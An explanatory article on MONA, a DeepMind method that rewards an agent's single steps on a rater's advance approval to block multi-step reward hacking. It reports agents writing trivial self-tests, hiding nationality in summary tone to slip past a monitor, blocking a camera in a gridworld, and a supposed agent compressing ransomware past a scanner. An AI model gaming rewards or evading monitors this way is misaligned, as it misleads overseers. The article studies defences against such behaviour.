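# Helping raters judge an AI agent's steps in advance: AI assistance, simulated rollouts, debate and task decomposition

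## What does it mean to train an agent on approval of single steps?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system by trial and error. The system, called an agent, takes an action in some situation and receives a number, the reward, that scores how well it did. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy, and training adjusts the policy so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. The agent may be a program that plays Go, or a language model that writes code, runs commands and reads their output. In most RL, the reward depends on the outcome, such as whether the agent wins the game or its code passes the tests.

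An agent can instead be rewarded for single steps that a rater approves. The rater, who may be a person, an AI model or the two together, looks at one step and judges how useful it will be later, without seeing what comes of it. Training then reinforces that step based only on its own score. The most developed version is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) named in *MONA*. *MONA* defines a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, so a step might be one turn of a conversation or one request to a web server. The researchers designed the method to counter a failure called reward hacking.

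### Two kinds of reward hack

An agent hacks its reward when it earns a high score in a way its designers would reject if they understood what it had done. Developers commonly reward coding models for passing a test suite. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that nearly every model tested on hard problems searched for the finished answer instead of deriving it. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, compared two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and the same initial training on text. The model that then went through RL took illegitimate shortcuts in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for the other. All of their later training differed, so RL may not account for the whole gap, but we would expect a gap in this direction if optimising against a flawed score teaches an agent to exploit the flaws.

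Farquhar and colleagues divide these failures by how many steps they need. In a single-step reward hack, one undesired action gets a high score. The usual example is a chatbot that tells users what they already believe because users rate agreement highly. In a multi-step reward hack, an undesired plan gets a high total score that requires at least two of its steps, neither of which would be enough alone. For example, in the team's toy gridworld, Camera Dropbox, an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both. Blocking the camera earns no points, but the agent can't get the second point without doing it.

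Longer plans are harder to rate, and not only because there is more to read. Early steps can disable the checks on later ones, as the blocked camera does. A long sequence can also carry the agent into situations no person has met before, where the rater has little to go on except the reward number. In a companion blog post, also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add that developers choose how long a step is and can keep it short enough that one bad step does limited damage. Their method removes the reward for multi-step hacks but does nothing about single-step ones, on the assumption that those are easier to catch. Whether that holds depends on the step size, since a very long or very consequential step is also hard to evaluate.

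### Two training objectives

Ordinary RL looks for the policy that best balances reward now against reward later. At step $i$ it aims for

$$\pi(s_i) = \operatorname{argmax}_{a}\Big( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^{2} r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_{T}\big]\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, and $\pi(s_i)$ is the action the policy $\pi$ picks there. The operator $\operatorname{argmax}_{a}$ returns the available action $a$ that makes the whole bracket largest. The reward for taking action $a$ in the present situation is $r(s_i,a)$, and $r_{i+1}$ to $r_T$ are the rewards at the later steps, up to the last one, $T$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces rewards more the later they come. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the agent's own later choices under its policy and over the ways the environment might respond. The value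 function of the next situation is this expected sum of later rewards if the policy acts from there on.

RL gets most of its power from that second term, which lets a reward at the end of a task strengthen a move near the beginning, even if no one understands why the move helped. Blocking the camera earns no points when it happens, but ordinary RL still reinforces it because the agent earns two points later as a result.

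Myopic training deletes the second term, which amounts to setting $\gamma$ to zero. An agent trained that way on the environment's reward alone would often learn little, because most moves in a long task earn nothing at the time. MONA therefore puts the future back in, and takes it from the rater:

$$\pi(s_i) = \operatorname{argmax}_{a}\Big( r^{I}(s_i,a) + r^{A}(s_i,a)\Big)$$

The instantaneous reward $r^{I}$ is the reward the environment gives for this step, which is often zero until the task is finished. The non-myopic approval $r^{A}$ is the rater's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. A single score can cover both, as it did in the team's experiments with language models.

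Training on approval requires only a small change to ordinary RL code. The agent runs through the whole task, then the training program splits the record into one-step episodes, attaches an approval score to each, and applies a standard RL update. The resulting agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns them because a rater judged each step worth taking, whereas an ordinary RL agent learns them because their outcomes were rewarded.

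Chatbot training is already close to training on approval of single steps, since human raters typically score one reply at a time. David Lindner, a member of the DeepMind team, made this comparison in an interview with Filan (2025), *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. He imagined raters reviewing an hour of a research agent's work and judging whether the approach is sound, whereas ordinary RL might let the agent run for a day and then score the result.

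### An experiment with self-written tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two objectives on a two-step coding task. They gave the agent, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, a programming problem in plain English. It first wrote ten test cases, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should return, and then wrote the program. The task imitates a situation where developers cannot check the work themselves and need the agent's help to define success.

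Each step had its own score. Another copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose weights stayed fixed during training, rated the tests. It gave a test 1 point if the input was valid and the expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of those held, and 0 otherwise, then averaged the points. The rubric did not include coverage, meaning whether the tests together would expose a bad program. The program's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for every character of code. The test-writing score had a tenth of the weight of the coding score.

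The model could already solve problems of this kind, so the team told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training. The dataset had 1,149 problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. Each problem had ten to twenty reference tests, which were not used in the reward. Both agents trained on the same scores, but ordinary RL, unlike MONA, also used the program's score to reward the earlier step of writing tests.

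After 300 to 400 training steps both agents made fewer obvious mistakes, but their tests had begun to differ. In one problem, the agents had to write a function that capitalises the first and last letter of every word. The ordinary RL agent tested it only on single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent included whole sentences, single letters and a lone space. By about 500 training steps the ordinary RL agent was plainly hacking. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with the already sorted numbers 1 to 5 as input, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Later in training the ordinary RL agent settled into repeating one test and returning a constant. Averaged over ten random seeds, it earned more training reward than the MONA agent but scored worse on the held-out tests.

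Much of this is explained by the experiment's weights, which were 0.1 for test quality and 1 for the share of tests passed. Suppose, with invented scores, that thorough tests earn a quality score of 1 and the agent's program passes 60% of them, while trivial tests earn 0.7 and the program passes them all. Thorough tests then total 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and trivial tests 0.07 + 1 = 1.07, so ordinary RL reinforces trivial tests. MONA compares only the quality terms, 0.1 and 0.07, when it updates the test-writing step, so it reinforces thorough tests. The length penalty pushed ordinary RL further toward trivial tests. It subtracted between 0.2 and 1 point for typical answers, and 1 point was as much as a program could gain by passing every test, so the agent gained a lot by writing tests that a one-line program could pass.

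The invented scores assume, though, that the rater liked the thorough tests at least slightly better. Under the written rubric, ten copies of one correct test deserve full marks. Filan asked Lindner why the MONA agent would not write trivial tests, which are the shortest, if they scored the same as thorough ones. Lindner replied that equal scores would create no pressure towards trivial tests and that the model did not start out inclined to write them. He then conceded that the automatic rater was probably not judging correctness alone. It seemed to have some bias towards more comprehensive tests, and he thought this was probably the main reason the MONA agent avoided trivial ones. The team never ran a version that rewarded only correctness. The rater's prompt may have encouraged the bias, since it describes the final score as the suite's "overall quality and effectiveness".

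Lindner defended the rater as a fair model of a person, who would also find ten identical tests odd without being able to say exactly what a good suite needs. That seems right. The ordinary RL agent hacked even though it had the same rater with the same bias, so the bias cannot explain the difference between the two agents. The experiment supports the claim that a weak preference in the rater can be enough to steer the agent once later rewards no longer outweigh it. But it did not test a rater with no preference at all, in which case the outcome would depend entirely on the habits the model brings to training.

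MONA did not stop every hack in this environment either. In some runs the agent wrote a program with a long chain of conditions, one for each test, that returned the expected output without solving the problem. This hack takes place entirely within the coding step, and only the penalty for long programs removed the incentive for it.

### Incentives, and why step scores alone do not protect

Farquhar and colleagues also give a short proof about incentives (Theorem 3.1). It uses a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from an agent's decision to the things it affects, and from those to the rewards that count for that decision. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could do better by controlling that quantity directly. In such a diagram, the agent has this incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through the quantity, to a reward that counts.

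In ordinary RL, every later reward counts, so the agent has an incentive to influence every later state. MONA counts only the current step's reward and approval, so the agent has an incentive to influence its present situation and score, but none to influence later states or rewards.

Under the theorem, an agent that can make a poor step look promising to the rater still gains by doing so. The proof also assumes that approval depends only on the present step. If the rater waited to see the outcome before scoring, the score would depend on later events and the incentive to set up later hacks would return, so it matters how approval is produced. The theorem also covers only what training rewards, and doesn't guarantee how a trained agent will behave. A step that sets up a later hack might happen to look good to the rater for unrelated reasons. An agent might also acquire its own goals, reason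 about them, and choose an action now that commits its later behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues accept both possibilities and offer no guarantee against them, but argue that stumbling on a hack by accident is much less dangerous than a training process that searches for one.

Scoring each step provides protection only if training does not pass later rewards back to earlier steps. The ordinary RL agent in the coding experiment also received a score for its tests, but that score was one term in a sum, so the agent could give up part of it for a larger reward later. An agent trained this way learns to follow a process that looks good and also gets the high outcome reward, by whatever undetected means.

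A second experiment by the same team puts a monitor in this position. An agent summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any allusion to nationality in the summary. The agent trained with ordinary RL almost never triggered the monitor, yet it made better decisions than anyone could make without knowing the nationality. It had learned to describe English applicants in a more doubtful tone than otherwise identical Welsh ones. When the researchers swapped the nationality and left the rest of the application and the right answer unchanged, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent trained on the same scores and performed about as well as possible without using nationality.

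In one run of that experiment, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that mentioning nationality earned a bonus, but the ordinary RL agent still hid it in the tone. The penalty had therefore not caused the concealment, and the researchers suspect that the model was reluctant to mention nationality from the start. The step score made little difference with either sign, because the agent was learning mainly from the later reward for a correct decision.

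Farquhar and colleagues expect the same mechanism to matter more with more capable agents. They imagine an agent, trained to make money, that discovers ransomware. A scanner on its outgoing code catches the attack, and the developers add a penalty for triggering the scanner. Ordinary RL could then teach the agent to compress the malicious code until the scanner misses it. MONA would reward compression only if the rater judged it a useful step in its own right, and the rater has no reason to do so, even if they have never thought about hidden code.

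### Where the idea came from

In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which would choose the action their overseer would rate most highly after long consideration, rather than pursue a goal. Lindner told Filan that this proposal already contained many of the relevant ideas. It also had the main limitation, since such an agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer.

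The research organisation Ought generalised the point in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), using the example of a business adviser. Developers could train the adviser on returns, so that it learns to make decisions that look good in hindsight. Or they could train it to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to help evaluate them thoroughly. Ought preferred advance judgment for two reasons. Nobody can collect outcome data for many of the most important questions, such as the effects of a policy over decades, and a capable system will eventually game any outcome measure it is trained on. Ought also expected constant pressure to train on outcomes instead, because developers can nearly always improve a given metric by optimising the whole system for it.

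According to Lindner, some people once used "process supervision" for exactly what MONA does. The term has since come to mean giving feedback on individual steps while still training the agent to maximise the sum of that feedback, an approach that failed in both DeepMind experiments. The team started out studying process supervision but ended up coining a new name, and Lindner predicted that its meaning would also change in about two years.

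### The approval ceiling

If training reinforces only steps whose value the rater can see, the agent will miss good steps as well as bad ones. This limit on what the agent can learn is called the approval ceiling. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate it with Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. Ordinary RL could discover it because the rules of Go define winning perfectly and the win reinforced every move that led to it. A human rater scoring the move in advance would probably have marked it down, and MONA would then have trained the agent not to play it.

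The ceiling on the agent's performance is higher than what the rater could do alone, because recognising a good step is usually easier than thinking of it. Lindner said that he often finds his students' research proposals excellent, though he could not have written them himself. How much higher the ceiling is depends partly on mathematics, and with an ideal rater there would be no ceiling. But real raters are not ideal, and an agent can be harmless without being very useful.

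An agent that never hacks can still fail at its task most of the time, so a hacking rate of zero is not enough to judge it by. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives an example from the gridworld with the two boxes. In the original data, the agent trained with ordinary RL blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases, while the agent trained with MONA and a perfect rater never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect rater with models that had learned from examples to predict intended and hacking behaviour. With the best calibrated of these, the agent still never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, against roughly a million in the original, and Heath attributes the shortfall mainly to too little optimisation. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well such an agent could do with more training.

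Farquhar and colleagues thought the method sacrificed too much performance to be worth using on the AI systems of early 2025, and advised developers to monitor for reward hacking instead. They intended it for later systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. Relying on a rater's judgment would limit those systems' performance the most, because they would see so much that their raters do not.

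Most proposals for raising the ceiling try to help the rater judge a step better in advance. An AI critic can point out flaws in the step, and a search for evidence can supply facts the rater lacks. A simulated rollout continues the task from the step, under some policy, to show where it leads. In a debate, AI systems argue about the step in front of a judge. One reader of the team's blog post sketched a version in which one model argues for an action, another argues against it, and a third decides. Task decomposition, which Ought regarded as the fundamental problem to solve, breaks a long judgment into questions short enough to answer reliably. Any of these can inform the rater's score without removing the protection, as long as the score doesn't depend on what the agent's step actually causes. Simulated rollouts come closest to breaking this condition, because their purpose is to show the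 rater consequences.

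## How capable can an agent become if each step must look good to its rater?

In principle, an agent trained on approval can become as capable as any other, because the rater's scores limit its capability, not the training method. Farquhar and colleagues prove this in an appendix, along with a more modest result about raters who are merely competent. Both proofs assume that the scores are exact and that training finds the best-scoring action in every situation. They also measure success by the environment's reward, so they show how much reward an agent could get, but not whether its designers would want what it does.

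### Approval as a value function

Suppose the rater judges a step by asking how much reward would follow if a particular policy, $\pi$, finished the task from there. The approval for taking action $a$ in situation $s_i$ is then

$$r^{A}(s_i,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[V_\pi(s_{i+1})\big]$$

Here $s_{i+1}$ is the situation that follows and $V_\pi$ is the value function of $\pi$. A MONA agent picks the action with the highest sum of instantaneous reward and approval, which in this case is

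$$Q_\pi(s_i,a) = r^{I}(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_\pi(s_{i+1})\big]$$

This is the total reward for taking $a$ once and then handing the task over to $\pi$.

By Theorem C.3, if $\pi$ is an optimal policy, meaning that no other policy earns more from any situation, then the MONA agent is optimal too. The proof uses a standard result in RL, the Bellman optimality condition, under which an action is optimal exactly when it maximises the immediate reward plus the value of what follows under optimal play. The MONA agent maximises that same sum. It doesn't have to look ahead because the scores already include the value of what follows, just as a chess player who knew the exact value of every position would only have to compare the positions one move away.

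The DeepMind researchers call this an existence proof. It is not a practical method, because a rater who could compute the value function of an optimal policy would hardly need to train an agent. The approval used in the theorem also doesn't prevent reward hacking. In Camera Dropbox, the policy that earns the most measured reward blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes, so approval based on its value function would teach the agent to do the same. As Filan pointed out to Lindner, the method is ordinary RL again if approval is simply the true long-run value of each action under the actual reward function.

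Theorem C.4 lets $\pi$ be any policy, such as the one the rater would follow if they did the task themselves. If $\pi'$ is the policy that MONA training produces, then in every situation $s$

$$V_{\pi'}(s) \ge V_\pi(s)$$

To see why, suppose the agent chooses one action and the rater then takes over. The rater's usual action is among the agent's options, so the agent's choice can't lead to less reward than the rater would have earned alone. The same argument applies in the next situation, so letting the agent choose two actions before the rater takes over is at least as good as letting it choose one. Repeating the argument until the agent chooses every action gives the theorem. Textbooks call this policy improvement, and MONA performs one round of it. An agent that copies the rater perfectly earns only $V_\pi$, so imitation gives no improvement.

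The theorem guarantees that the agent does at least as well as the rater, but it doesn't guarantee any particular amount of improvement. By the usual textbook argument, the agent does strictly better than the rater in at least one situation unless the rater is already optimal, but the gain may be tiny. The guarantee also depends on the rater's scores being exact. If a rater who would earn 5 points thinks another action leads to 6 when it really leads to 3, the agent will learn that action and do worse than the rater.

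### An example with one good surprise and one bad one

The numbers in this example are invented. A rater has a habitual action worth 5 points. The agent could also take action A, an unfamiliar action B, or action C, which sets up tampering with the reward. The value of each depends on who continues the task afterwards.

| Action | Value if the rater continues | Measured reward under the best-scoring continuation | True worth under that continuation |
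|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual action | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B, unfamiliar | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| C, tampering set-up | 1 | 15 | 0 |

An unaided rater who scores each action by how well they could continue from it themselves gives A the highest score. The agent learns A and earns 6, one point more than it would by imitating the rater. It misses B, which is worth 10, because the rater would not know how to continue from there. The same ignorance keeps the agent away from C, since setting up tampering that the rater would never exploit looks like a waste of time to them.

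If the rater has a helper, such as an AI system or a team of experts, that recognises that B is worth 10 and C nothing, the value of the best action the agent can learn rises from 6 to 10. But the help has to continue after the first step. An agent that takes B and then carries on as the rater would have done without help ends up with 4, less than the rater's habit earns.

A helper that predicts only measured reward correctly predicts 6 for A, 10 for B and 15 for C. A rater who uses these predictions as scores trains the agent to tamper. Better forecasting can therefore make the outcome worse, unless someone also checks whether the predicted reward comes from doing the task.

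Developers could try to raise the limit on the agent's capability without a helper by repeating the improvement. They would train an agent, calculate its value function, and use that as the approval for the next round. If they calculate value from measured reward, the agent learns to take C by round two. Suppose that a single change to the rater's habits is enough either to continue well after B or to exploit the tampering after C. Round one improves the policy in every situation that training visits, including those that follow B and C. The agent learns to take A at the start, to continue better after B, and to exploit the tampering after C for an immediate measured reward of 15. In round two, the scores are based on the new policy and are 6 for A, 10 for B and 15 for C, so the agent learns to take C at the start.

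Each round moves the measured reward back one step, so a longer tampering plan would take more rounds. Developers who continued until nothing changed would be running policy iteration, a standard method for finding the policy with the highest measured reward. If someone judged true worth in every round instead, training would settle on B in round two. Iterated amplification, a proposal to keep improving the rater with help from the latest agent, needs such sound judgment in every round.

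### When is judging a step easier than thinking of it?

In the example, the agent beats imitation because it searches. The rater habitually takes one action in each situation, while the agent can try many and keep whichever scores best. The rater only has to recognise that A leads somewhere good, not think of it first. Farquhar and colleagues expect this advantage of judging over generating to hold widely.

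Lindner told Filan that his feedback on research proposals could produce an agent much better at research than he is. With stronger researchers as raters, the agent might be better still. He hoped it would be significantly superhuman and good enough for work such as automating alignment research, but he did not claim it would match what a well-specified outcome reward could achieve.

The two language-model experiments do not test this hope. In the coding task, the researchers told the agent, but not the rater, to act as a bad programmer, so the rater was probably the more competent of the two. In the loan task, training produced an agent that made much better decisions than the model it started from. When a frozen copy of the original model made decisions using the MONA agent's summaries, it earned only about half as much reward as the trained agent. But the agent learned to decide better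 from a reward that the environment gave on the final step for each correct decision. The rater judged only whether the summary mentioned nationality.

Judging a step isn't always easier than generating one. A step may be good only because of a continuation that the rater can't imagine, as with Action B. In other cases, judging takes as much skill as generating. Checking a mathematical proof is usually much easier than finding it, but predicting whether a new line of research will succeed may be about as hard as choosing one.

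Searching for highly rated actions also finds actions that the rater has overrated. Suppose an agent tries 100 actions, all worth 5, and the rater's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The top action will score about 7.5, and training will reinforce it although it is no better than the rest. Random errors mostly waste effort. A systematic error is more serious, because every action that triggers it gets an inflated score and the agent can learn to trigger it.

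### The Go experiment that nobody seems to have run

Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubted that AlphaGo's move 37 is a good example of a step that approval would have discouraged, although it is the standard one. Commentators found the move unusual rather than foolish, and Lee Sedol thought about it for a long time. A top professional in 2016 might have rated it highly even if a strong amateur would not have.

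According to Filan, some of the opening moves that Go programs discovered fit the argument better. They look bad on their own, and people accept them only after playing out about ten more moves, in a game that typically lasts about 200. A rater who could look ten moves ahead would therefore approve many moves that a rater judging the board at a glance would reject.

Filan proposed training a program like AlphaGo with approval from the value function of a 5-dan amateur, a good player but far below professional level, to see how much stronger than the amateur it became. An existing Go program of that strength could stand in for the person, and in one variant it could look some moves ahead before scoring. Lindner thought this was a great proposal. He expected the agent to miss some exceptional moves but thought it might still become significantly superhuman. He also suggested having a team of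 experts debate each move. Both thought someone outside DeepMind could run the experiment, since open-source versions of AlphaGo exist, although Filan warned that training them takes a lot of computing power. Nobody appears to have published a result.

A rough estimate might not require any training. Modern Go programs include a neural network that estimates who will win from a given position. Researchers could freeze a network of amateur strength, have it score the position after every legal move, and always play the move with the best score. Perfect MONA training on that network's scores would produce the same player. If the scores were exact for a given fixed opponent, Theorem C.4 would guarantee that this player did at least as well as the amateur against that opponent.

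Real scores would contain errors, which could matter a great deal. A network trained on amateur games has had few examples of the positions that amateurs avoid, and picking the highest-scoring of several hundred moves favours those it overrates. Even very strong evaluators have such weaknesses. Researchers have trained adversaries that beat a superhuman Go program by leading it into serious blunders, although these adversaries lose to human amateurs.

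However, the Go experiment could only help measure the ceiling. Go's reward has no flaw for an agent to hack, so the experiment would not test the protection.

### How much do the rater's errors cost?

*Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018), a theory paper that predates MONA, gives a partial answer. It studies an agent that learns with the help of an oracle, a function that estimates the cost of the rest of the task from each situation. Cost is negative reward, so the oracle plays the same role as approval based on a value function. When the oracle is perfect, the agent only needs to optimise one step at a time, which agrees with Theorem C.3.

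Sun and colleagues then suppose that the oracle's estimates differ from the true optimal values by $\epsilon$. They construct a task in which the agent that optimises one step at a time falls short of the best policy by an amount of the order

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The estimates in this task are all close to the truth but put the actions in the wrong order, and the agent's choice depends only on the order. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the shortfall is about 99 times the error, ignoring constant factors. The multiplier is large because the agent can repeat a slightly wrong choice at every step of a long task.

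If the agent instead optimises over $k$ steps and consults the oracle only at the end of them, the shortfall is at most of the order

$$\frac{\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma^{k}}\,\epsilon$$

For $k = 10$ and the same discount factor, this is about 9.5 times the error. The researchers also tested a practical version on several simulated control tasks. Looking further ahead could produce significantly better policies than optimising one step with the same imperfect oracle.

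These results are compatible with Theorem C.4, because an agent can beat its rater and still be far from the best policy. But this analysis assumes that the measured reward is exactly what the designers want, so an agent that optimises over more steps only gets better. If the reward is flawed, optimising over more steps can also let the agent learn a multi-step hack.

### Optimising over more than one step

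Farquhar and colleagues describe a compromise of this kind, called M-step myopia. The agent adds up its rewards over a window of steps, and the rater's approval covers everything after the window. If $M$ is the number of steps in the window, so that $M=1$ is MONA, the agent's objective is

$$\pi(s_i) = \operatorname{argmax}_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M-1}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^{I}(s_j,a_j) \;+\; r^{A}(s_{i+M-1},a_{i+M-1})\Big]$$

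The sum covers a window of $M$ steps, starting with the current one. It contains the environment's rewards for those steps, and its last term is the approval for the final step. A window as long as the whole task gives ordinary RL. Lowering the discount factor would also make an agent more short-sighted, but the influence of later rewards would fade gradually, whereas a window counts nearby rewards almost fully and does not directly count any beyond it.

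Rewards outside the window can still affect the present step indirectly, even though the formula seems to exclude them. Each later step inside the window has its own window, which extends further into the future. Rewards in that further stretch influence how the agent behaves at the later step, and that behaviour affects the return on the present one. The researchers find the effects hard to predict, but probably more benign than those of optimising directly for the whole task.

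A longer window does not always bring more reward either. The appendix contains a small counterexample, which Lindner described to Filan from memory. One path gives rewards of +1, −10 and then +100, and the other gives −1, +10 and then −100. An agent that counts one step takes the first path and ends with a total of 91. An agent that counts two steps compares −9 with +9, takes the second path and ends with −91. An agent that counts all three steps takes the first path. Lindner said the team tried to find assumptions that would rule out such cases and support a general guarantee, but found none they were happy with.

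### Noisy approval in Camera Dropbox

In the gridworld with two boxes and a camera, the team could vary approval quality and window length separately. Most experiments used a four-by-four grid and episodes of at most 50 moves. The agent earned points for boxes and lost 0.01 points for every move.

The researchers computed the approval for each move instead of having a person rate it. They first found the best policy for an intended reward that gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for each further box, then used that policy's value function as approval. Lindner told Filan that the value function counts the measured reward that this well-behaved policy would earn. Blocking the camera gets no extra approval, because the well-behaved policy would not then push in a second box. In this respect, blocking the camera is like action C when the rater continues the task.

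To imitate a less competent rater, the team added random numbers to the approval, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of up to 0.9, nearly the value of a box. They trained the agents with value iteration, which computes a value for every situation in repeated passes. Each pass carries reward information back by one step, so the number of passes sets the length of the window. In this implementation, the reward includes the approval at every step, not only at the end of the window.

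With perfect approval and a one-step window, the agent pushed in a single box as intended. As the window grew, the agent began to block the camera, at first only from starting positions where the hack takes few moves. With noisy approval and a short window, the agent often failed to finish the task. A longer window helped because the agent could then find the reward for the first box by its own optimisation. Lindner said windows of about 5 to 15 steps produced good behaviour even with noisy approval.

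Noise narrows the range of safe windows mainly by raising its lower end, because an agent with a worse rater needs a longer window before it can do the task. However good the rater is, the agent discovers the hack once its window covers the moves from blocking the camera to collecting the extra reward. In a version with four boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera, and longer windows were safe when it needed more. Developers of a real system would not know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they could not work out a safe window in advance.

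In another experiment, an agent with no approval needed a longer window to solve the task, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval. Bad approval can therefore be less safe than none, although removing approval makes the agent less capable.

Lindner was surprised that noise did so little harm, but he called random noise a fairly benign kind of error. Dangerous hacks tend to be subtle, so random scores are unlikely to lead an agent all the way through one. But a rater with a consistent bias might repeatedly reward the early steps of a hack. Lindner did not expect this to be common, partly because he hoped people would correct a bias once someone pointed it out, but he considered the question open.

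An agent might avoid hacking only because it never tries the hack. To rule this out, the researchers started with a neural network that always blocked the camera and trained it with MONA, using perfect approval. It unlearned the hack and learned to push in one box, in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch. This is good evidence that the training objective itself discourages the hack, at least when the rater is perfect.

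### Replacing the perfect rater with a learned one

In March 2026, Heath attempted to build an imperfect rater rather than add noise to a perfect one. He used DeepMind's released data as his benchmark. In that data, MONA with perfect approval cut hacking from 91.5% to 0% and raised intended behaviour from 7.7% to 99.9%.

The score from Heath's learned rater is the predicted probability of intended behaviour minus the predicted probability of hacking. Two simple statistical models predict these probabilities from the move, the situation and the time step. He varied the number of training examples, the window length and the calibration method. Calibration adjusts the predictions so that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. The best calibrated version learned from 512 examples and used a window of one step. This is the version whose agent never hacked and behaved as intended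 in 11.9% of cases. In the other 88% or so, it did neither.

Heath's learned-rater runs lasted only 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the DeepMind runs. Most of Heath's results also come from a single random seed, while the DeepMind figures average ten trials. The best agent's average true return was −0.363. An agent that wanders for all 50 moves without pushing in a box scores −0.5, so this result is consistent with an agent that usually runs out of time.

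An agent that can barely push one box into the hole is unlikely to block the camera and push in two, so the 0% hacking rate is little evidence that the learned rater protects against hacking. Heath notes that the rater's signal may have been too weak to teach any coherent behaviour. With a million steps of training, the agent might learn the task, or it might exploit the rater's errors and start hacking again.

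Even a successful long run would differ from the situation MONA is meant for, because the model that predicts hacking was trained on examples in which the hack was already labelled. A rater who faces a plan that nobody understands has no such labels.

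## Which kinds of foresight can a rater use without rewarding manipulation again?

A rater may look ahead in any way except by checking what the step actually causes. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues allow the rater to ask the agent why the step is a good idea, run a prediction market on it, or spend thousands of hours researching its likely effects. Their paper adds scoring rules that developers write by hand, models trained on human preferences, and AI raters that apply written principles. These methods can take much longer than the step, because the rater can do the scoring offline.

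The rule excludes scores that developers calculate from results. For example, one way to score the steps of a mathematical solution automatically is to have a model finish the solution many times from each step and count how often it reaches the right answer. This method doesn't require anyone to understand the step, so in a task with a flawed reward, a step that sets up a hack would score highly whenever the hack succeeded. Shah, the senior author of *MONA*, would still show the rater the situation immediately after the step. He thinks this is safe and would prevent simple mistakes, such as approving a click on the wrong link.

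Waiting longer to score brings the original problem back, even if training remains myopic. Suppose the rater watches the whole task and then scores each step separately. If ten steps together trick the rater into thinking that the result is excellent, the rater will score all ten highly. Ordinary RL would have reinforced the same steps by passing the final reward back to them. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo made this argument online in 2020, after Shah suggested to him that raters could look at the full record before scoring. Shah agreed that a rater who worries about manipulation over a certain number of steps shouldn't wait that many steps before scoring.

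### Six ways to produce approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six methods between guessing the future and replaying it, in roughly decreasing order of safety. They rank the methods by outcome dependence, the degree to which a step's approval is computed from real or simulated results rather than from the rater's own judgment. They expect more outcome dependence to increase measured reward, some of it from hacks, and to reduce safety. They did not test the whole range.

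The loan task shows how the methods differ. The agent's hack is to summarize English applicants in a more doubtful tone, which lets their nationality affect the later decision.

The most cautious rater predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves a step if it would help them. The agent can learn steps the rater would not have thought of, as long as the rater would know what to do next. For example, a doubtful tone doesn't help a rater who would decide by the applicant's cash flow, so they have no reason to score it higher. The first step of a hack gets a high score only if it also seems to help with honest work.

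A less restrictive method is for the rater to predict how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does. The rater can then also approve steps whose value they understand but which they couldn't follow up themselves, as a manager can approve an engineer's request for an instrument the manager can't operate. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their main language-model experiments. However, the rating then depends on the rater's belief about what the agent can do. A rater who has noticed that the agent tends to decide well after summaries with a doubtful tone might approve of the tone for that reason, without knowing why it works.

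The rater can also delegate the prediction to a more capable predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market. The agent can then learn any step whose value the predictor understands. But this creates a principal–agent problem, because the rater can't fully check the predictor's work and the predictor's interests may differ from the rater's. Traders might notice that the summary reveals nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and never mention the reason. The rater would then reward the hack without knowing about it.

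In the next method, the rater finishes the task in a realistic simulator, or in the real environment, and bases the approval on the reward they achieve. The agent can then learn steps whose benefits the rater discovers only by acting. The method still gives no reward for a hack that the rater would almost never complete. But it rewards hacks that the rater completes unknowingly, so the agent gains by nudging the rater towards them. For example, a rater who reads a doubtful summary may reject a loan applicant without realising that the tone influenced them. Farquhar and colleagues saw this happen when a frozen model made the loan decisions.

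If the agent finishes the task in the simulator instead, it can learn any strategy that works there, including strategies nobody understands. With a perfect simulator, the incentives are similar to those of ordinary RL, and the doubtful tone earns its full reward. With an imperfect one, the agent has no incentive to use features of the real world that the simulator lacks. For example, if nationality had no connection with repayment in the simulator, the tone would earn no extra reward. Farquhar and colleagues consider this better than nothing, but say developers could just as well run ordinary RL in the simulator. An inaccurate simulator may also reward steps that exploit its errors.

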